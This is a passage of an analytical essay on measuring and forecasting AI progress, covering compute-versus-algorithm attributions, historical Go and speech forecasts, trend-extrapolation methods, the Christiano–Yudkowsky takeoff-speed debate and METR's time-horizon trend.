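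The estimated pace also depends on the accuracy threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that choosing a different one could change the estimate about tenfold. An old network can reach a low threshold with some extra compute, so newer designs look only slightly better, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a high one.

One study fits a statistical model to published ImageNet networks, using each one's compute, number of training images and year, which avoids having to choose a threshold. To divide the gain from an older network to a newer one among these factors, the study switches them from old to new values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect.

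| From AlexNet to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |

ResNet-50 belongs to the family of networks that won the 2015 contest, so its row is the most relevant to the ImageNet record. After AlexNet, that record's log error fell by an average of 0.57 a year. Crudely removing 35 percent of this for compute leaves 0.37, almost three times the 0.13 drop in the year before AlexNet. More compute doesn't seem to account for the whole bend. However, "algorithms" in this model means anything that improved with the year of publication, including the extra work that researchers put into tuning.

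### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Splitting progress into algorithms and compute assumes that an algorithm's advantage is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language systems used before 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of about 77.

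By the same kind of extrapolation, language models in 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between network size and the amount of training text. The benefit of both changes grows with scale. The smaller improvements the researchers tested together raised efficiency less than tenfold.

The measured pace of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. The researchers conclude that growing budgets, rather than a stream of new ideas, may explain much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress.

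The experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters per network. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the conclusions require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. It also finds that estimates of yearly efficiency gains in language model training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their error margins. Even estimates that agree may refer to different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three that imply halving times of six to eight months and argues that two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

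Better data is another possible source of these gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest text made training 12 times as efficient, while the newest design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They think new designs helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible to use more compute.

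This work on language models compares one kind of deep learning with another, so it bears on 2012 only by analogy. If deep networks' advantage over hand-designed systems also grew with scale, that would help explain why neural networks brought only small gains in speech recognition in the 1990s and large ones twenty years later. Karpathy's experiment suggests something similar for vision, since a miniature Transformer did badly when limited to the compute of the 1989 network.

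### Data and research effort

The organisers of the 2012 ImageNet contest gave every team the same training images, so extra data can't explain why AlexNet beat its rivals. It also can't explain Microsoft's 2011 speech result, because Microsoft compared a deep network with the older method on the same recordings. Extra data may help explain the timing, since a network as large as AlexNet needed a collection as large as ImageNet to learn from.

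The older methods also improved with more data, but each further gain required far more of it. Grace cites two studies of speech recognisers for broadcast news, in which multiplying the training data by a given factor lowered the word error rate by about the same number of points each time. Extending those trends to zero errors gives between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings, or about 70 to 1,100 years of continuous speech.

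The growth of research effort is harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion, and the US government's contract spending on AI rose from about $150 million to $728 million. These sums cover all kinds of AI work, including product development, and don't measure how many people were working on speech or image recognition.

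This money came too late to explain the first wins between 2009 and 2012, but it could help explain why progress stayed fast afterwards. Some of the money may only have kept progress from slowing. Hernandez and Brown cite an economic study that found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI also get harder to find, a fivefold rise in spending might speed up progress by much less than fivefold.

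### What would separate the two explanations?

The 2012 ImageNet contest shows only what each team achieved with the equipment it chose. The most direct test of how much compute mattered would be to train the 2011 winner's method and AlexNet's with the same amounts of compute, from very small to very large. If AlexNet's method needed, say, a tenth of the compute to reach any given level of accuracy, it would be the better method at every scale. If it was less accurate with little compute but more accurate with a lot, its main advantage would be that it improved more as compute increased.

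Comparing fields gives a partial answer. If deep learning mattered because it let programs benefit from faster hardware, it should have changed little in fields where programs already benefited from it. Chess fits this prediction, since its programs had been getting stronger with faster computers for decades and neural networks hardly changed the trend. Go fits less well, because its curve bent again when deep networks arrived, even though tree search had let Go programs benefit from faster computers since 2006. The hardware explanation can account for Go only if it includes the computing power that developers use for training.

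Training compute began to double 3.7 times as often around 2010. If each doubling had cut errors by the same proportion under old and new methods, errors should have started to fall 3.7 times as fast. The actual speed-ups were on either side of that figure, at about 2 times for speech and 4.5 times for images. However, Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump in compute when deep learning arrived, so the general trend in compute can't alone explain why AlexNet finished almost ten points ahead of its rivals in the same contest.

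The first wins are therefore stronger evidence of a better method than the fast progress that followed, which probably needed both the method and the spending. A long pause in compute growth would test whether the later progress needed the spending. Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress would slow substantially during such a pause. Epoch AI mentions a possible counterexample, a recent year in which language models improved without much growth in training compute, but thinks better data is the more likely reason.

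## Could trend extrapolation have predicted the shift?

Some researchers and hobbyists forecast progress in Go and speech recognition before deep learning took over. Their forecasts are a better test than any calculation made today, because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome.

### Forecasts made in advance

Most of the dated forecasts concern Go, where beating the best human players is a clear milestone. AlphaGo reached it in March 2016 by beating Lee Sedol four games to one.

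Brundage describes three of these forecasts. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the creator of Crazy Stone, guessed "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like making predictions. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

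Other forecasts were less expert or less careful. *Notch one more for computers* quotes a prediction from a 1997 New York Times article that a computer would need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. In 2011, a commenter in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed ten years. Members of the same forum voted in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* on how soon a program would hold the next rank.

Grace cites slides from January 2012 in which Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued that progress in speech was slowing towards a limit. Ernest Davis's essay on plateaus covers vision and language.

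| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 1997 | Go programs beat people in perhaps 100 years | 2016 | About 80 years too late |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Superhuman Go in 2015 | 2016 | One year too early |
| Forum commenter, 2011 | Superhuman Go in about 2021 | 2016 | Five years too late |
| 21 of 27 forum voters, March 2012 | A steady 7 dan program by March 2014 | 2016 | About two years too early |
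| Coulom, 2014 | Go wins without a handicap in about 2024 | 2016 | Eight years too late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Superhuman Go by 2020 | 2016 | Correct |
| Moore, 2012 | Errors on conversational speech level off at 20–50% | 5.5% and 10.3% on two kinds of phone call in 2017 | Wrong |
| Davis, 2012 | Most vision and language tasks stay well below human level | ImageNet's 2015 winner beat a trained person | Wrong for image classification |

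Yamashita's forecast was the most precise, but partly by luck. Go programs stalled soon after it and then improved very quickly, and these two deviations from its trend roughly cancelled out. In March 2015 the best programs were at about 5 or 6 dan. Extrapolating from there at the long-run pace of 0.8 to 1 stone a year would have predicted a win over a top professional in late 2018 or 2019. Extrapolating from the previous three years would not have produced a date, because the programs had stalled.

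The stall surprised close observers. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing list post from February 2012, lists the program Zen's rise from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 and states that there is "no principled reason" for it to stop. At that speed Zen would have reached 9 dan in 2015, the same year as in Yamashita's forecast. Instead, it reached 6 dan a month after the post and stayed there for more than three years.

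Coulom made his forecast during this stall, and it seems many others did too. *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016), an article in a Japanese computing journal, describes ten more years as the common expectation. That expectation was based on a match in March 2015, in which a former champion lost to a program that had four handicap stones but beat one that had three. Brundage warns that nobody surveyed experts properly, so the forecasts people quote may not be typical. Yamashita's may not be typical either, since people are more likely to remember an extrapolation that came true.

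Moore also looked at a curve, but his was flattening, and he took the flat part for a limit. His lower bound of 20 percent was already out of date for the easier Switchboard calls, where the record was about 16 percent. *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (Moore, 2011) describes surveys in which he asked speech researchers to guess when various events would happen. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) adds a fourth survey, from 2015, and reports growing confidence that some of the events would happen. By then deep networks had been setting speech records for about four years, so the researchers may have been reacting to the results instead of predicting them.

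Davis gave no date or score for translation, but in 2013 he stressed how hard it was to gain two BLEU points. The English-to-German record rose by almost eight points between 2014 and 2017.

### Right about the date, wrong about the method

Go programmers couldn't have learned what to work on from even a good extrapolation. Before AlphaGo appeared, three researchers who had helped develop the program Fuego wrote *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* for IEEE Spectrum. They expected Monte Carlo tree search, with more refinement and "a dash of knowledge", to reach the level of human grandmasters eventually. One of them, Jonathan Schaeffer, thought this could happen soon, although ten years earlier he had not expected to see it in his lifetime.

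In March 2012, Althofer asked forum members in *Provocative Question* how long it would be before professionals needed a handicap against programs. One answered at least five years. Another had trouble seeing how tree search could ever play like a top professional. That doubt was reasonable, since no program reached that level without deep networks. But anyone who used it to forecast playing strength would have been wrong, because a different method took over.

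### Extending the old lines

Korzekwa contrasts describing what happened with simulating past forecasts. Simulating forecasts can show how often extrapolation fails and by how much, but it is hard to guess which trend a forecaster would have chosen.

The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted by extending each record's earlier trend to 2017. The last column shows how much earlier or later the old trend would have reached the actual result.

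| Record | Trend extended | Forecast | Actual | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard speech | 2000–2002 | 4.8% errors | 5.5% | Under 2 years too optimistic |
| Switchboard speech | 2002–2011 | At least 12.7% errors | 5.5% | About 50 years or more too pessimistic |
| ImageNet | 2010–2011 | 15.1% errors | 2.25% | 21 years too pessimistic |
| English-to-German translation | 2013–2015 | 23.7 BLEU | 26.0 BLEU | Almost 3 years too pessimistic |
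| Go | Long-run average | 3,050 Elo | 5,185 Elo | 11 years too pessimistic, or about 7 after allowing for inflated ratings |

Extending the flat part of the Switchboard record produces the worst error in years, because a nearly flat line takes decades to reach a much lower error rate. Of the three error-rate forecasts, ImageNet's was the furthest off in proportion, at almost seven times the actual rate, and it was based on the shortest record. The translation forecast looks better partly because it covers only two years, compared with six for ImageNet. In chess, the earlier trend was at most about two years off when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

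The speech forecasts differ greatly. The older line gives a good forecast for 2017, but a forecaster in 2011 would have had to ignore the nine most recent years of results to use it, which few people would have defended at the time.

Korzekwa gives an example in which a forecaster should hardly use the trend line. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked extremely badly, and the second improved on it by nearly as much as the first had improved on mail ships. Someone extrapolating from the record would have missed the second improvement. But the second cable performed about as well as good cables elsewhere already did, so a forecaster should have asked how soon someone would pay for another attempt and get a normal cable working.

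### Christiano's case for trusting trends

In their 2021 debate over whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about extrapolation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano defined a gradual transformation as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. He still put the chance of an abrupt transformation at about one in three.

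Long trends are easier to trust partly because they already include earlier changes of method. Go programs gained about a stone a year for three decades, while programmers moved from handwritten rules to tree search. A forecaster could extend that line by assuming only that someone would find the next improvement at about the usual rate, whether or not it came from tree search. ImageNet's two-year record contained no change of method, so it gave no evidence that its trend would continue through one.

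Christiano's other argument is that progress becomes steadier as innovations attract investment. In his view, innovations can bring large jumps, but they start small, when few people are working on them and the stakes are low. As they become important, they attract money and turn into industries. In Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky suggests that the two disagree over whether advanced AI will resemble a single innovation or the performance of a whole industry, and Christiano accepts this description.

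Yudkowsky offers the Wright brothers' first aeroplane as a case of sudden success. Christiano answers that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that flying became an industry in the process. He sees AlexNet the same way, as a prototype that changed people's views very quickly. The larger improvements that came later were less surprising and helped to raise tens of billions of dollars.

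Christiano accepts that the atomic bomb comes closer to Yudkowsky's picture than almost any other technology. But he says that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that it came from a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending.

The investment argument fits the benchmark records for chess and Go but not for speech recognition. Steady, predictable gains could also be the cause of investment rather than its result, since they make a field attractive to invest in.

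A forecaster also has to define the field. In 2012 many specialists were working on image recognition, so a forecaster using the investment argument would have predicted smooth progress on ImageNet. But only one team entered a deep network. If the relevant field was deep learning for ordinary photographs, it was tiny, and a jump was no surprise. The argument is useful for forecasting only if the forecaster defines the field before seeing the result.

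### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replies that progress often looks smooth only after someone has found the right measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Someone who later plots the right quantity sees the same steady growth in both years, but nobody had that graph in time to predict the change.

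Constantin, for example, switched to log error only in 2017, when most of the ImageNet curve already existed. A forecaster using raw percentages in 2012 would have made a different prediction.

This objection is weaker for Go, because the graph of earlier progress predates AlphaGo. Christiano adds that the examples of gradual progress in other technologies are not handpicked either, because people had looked at all the cases they could find. That claim is too strong, because AI Impacts' collection contains many abrupt jumps, including some in important technologies.

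Yudkowsky also argues that smooth totals can hide important changes. World output is one of the smoothest measures that nobody had to handpick, but only because it adds up so many activities that a huge improvement in one may hardly show. An index that averages many AI benchmarks could hide a break in one field for the same reason.

The two also argue about human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that steady growth in size can suddenly produce new abilities. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas companies deliberately make AI more useful. He expects smooth progress in whatever people are trying to improve, but allows for jumps elsewhere.

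ImageNet is a problem for this reply, because contestants were already trying to reduce top-5 error, and it still fell by more than a third in 2012. Christiano could say that two years of contests were not enough to find all the easy gains. That is plausible, but the rule would then apply only to mature benchmarks.

Christiano's position is at least easier to test than Yudkowsky's, because someone who expects a trend to break but doesn't know when can't be proved wrong by any particular year's results. During the debate, Christiano repeatedly asked for a near-term prediction about AI on which they disagreed. One reader commented that Yudkowsky kept counting AlphaGo against Christiano without offering similar predictions that could be checked.

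### Watching a new method catch up

Plotting new methods alongside the record holder is a middle position between trusting the record and expecting it to break without warning. A new method often starts out worse than the old one, so its early results don't appear on a graph of records. AI Impacts gives the example of rockets overtaking aircraft. A graph of only the record holder changes direction when rockets take the lead, while a graph of both technologies shows rockets catching up before then.

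Suppose the best established method gets 25 percent of test items wrong and cuts its errors by 10 percent a year. A new method gets 60 percent wrong but cuts its errors by 30 percent a year. It will take the lead after about three and a half years, and the record will then improve three times as fast. The date depends heavily on how fast the new method improves. If its errors fall by only 20 percent a year, it will take the lead after almost seven and a half years.

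Christiano expects such warnings in large fields, where people notice a promising method and invest in it before it takes the lead. How much warning was there before deep learning took the lead?

In speech recognition, a forecaster would have had about two years' warning. Deep networks narrowly took the lead in recognising individual speech sounds in 2009, and the large improvement on telephone speech came in 2011.

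In **image recognition**, signs of the shift appeared about a year ahead. Neural networks won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011. In June 2012, about three months before AlexNet's win, Quoc Le's team presented its network for sorting pictures into 20,000 categories, known as the Google cat detector. Yann LeCun wrote in 2013 that it was already "totally passé".

**Translation** gave about a year on Edinburgh's fixed test, where the neural system was three points behind in 2015 and ahead in 2016.

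In **Go**, the warning came just over a year before the match with Lee Sedol. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey's network beat the old program GNU Go in 86 percent of games without any search. Chess Programming Wiki lists an *MIT Technology Review* headline from that month saying neural networks looked set to "thrash" the best human players. The headline was right about the method when many people still expected such a win to be ten years away.

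Results on small tasks before 2012 were a real but limited signal of the shift. They came from tests with different images and categories, so nobody could use them to plot a trend for neural networks in the ImageNet contest and predict when they would overtake older methods. An attentive observer could have expected deep networks to be tried on larger photographs and to do well, without knowing that they would win by ten points in 2012.

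Such signals are also easy to overrate if we remember only the newcomers that won. Neural networks showed small gains in speech recognition in the 1990s, but a forecaster who bet on them then would have waited about twenty years to be proved right. In chess, the neural program Giraffe was so far behind in 2015 that its results gave little reason to expect AlphaZero's success two years later.

Research on other technologies supports this caution. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) studied 14 technologies in four industries. It found that they improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement between jumps, and that the performance curves of rival technologies could cross several times or never. These findings contradicted a common theory that each new technology improves along an S-shaped curve that starts below the old one, crosses it once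 and ends above it. If AI methods behave this way, a plateau is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, and a new method's recent rate of improvement is an unreliable guide to when it will overtake the old one.

### What should a forecaster do?

The right forecast depends heavily on the pattern. In the invented record at the start, a new method arrives in year 6, and the error rate in year 12 ranges from 2.2 percent after a slope change to 15.5 percent after a restart.

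If a record shows a continuing trend, the forecaster should extrapolate from its longest comparable stretch and pay little attention to which method is leading. This works best when the stretch includes an earlier change of method, as it did in Go.

After a level shift, the forecaster should extrapolate from the new level at the old rate of improvement. Including the year of the jump when estimating that rate would make every later forecast too optimistic.

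After a trend's slope changes, forecasters should give the newer results most of the weight and update the forecast with each new one. The new pace may not last either, since progress on ImageNet and Switchboard later slowed.

When a benchmark record stops improving, a forecaster should first check whether people are still trying to beat it. If they have moved to another test, there is a serious possibility that future progress will match the pace from before the plateau. If they are still trying hard, the forecaster should give more weight to the plateau, but also to the chance that a different method will end it.

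When a new method first wins, nobody can tell a level shift from a slope change, so an honest forecast would give each some probability and predict a wide range of error rates. AI Impacts found a link between jumps and faster growth, which is a weak reason to lean towards a slope change.

### Recent bets on the trend

In its first study of time horizons, published in March 2025, METR extrapolated a trend that began with GPT-2 in 2019 and continued through a change of method, the arrival of reasoning models. From this, METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

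An early check suggests that the forecast was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, or 7 excluding the publicly available tasks.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters need more than extrapolation. They can also reason from first principles by asking what the human brain achieves with its resources, how much training data exists for a task, and how expensive it is to give a system feedback on its attempts.

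A forecaster could have done something similar for image recognition in 2011. ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled photographs, graphics processors had made training dozens of times faster, and convolutional networks had just beaten people at reading traffic signs. These facts, unlike the two earlier winning scores, would have justified expecting a strong neural-network entry within a few years.
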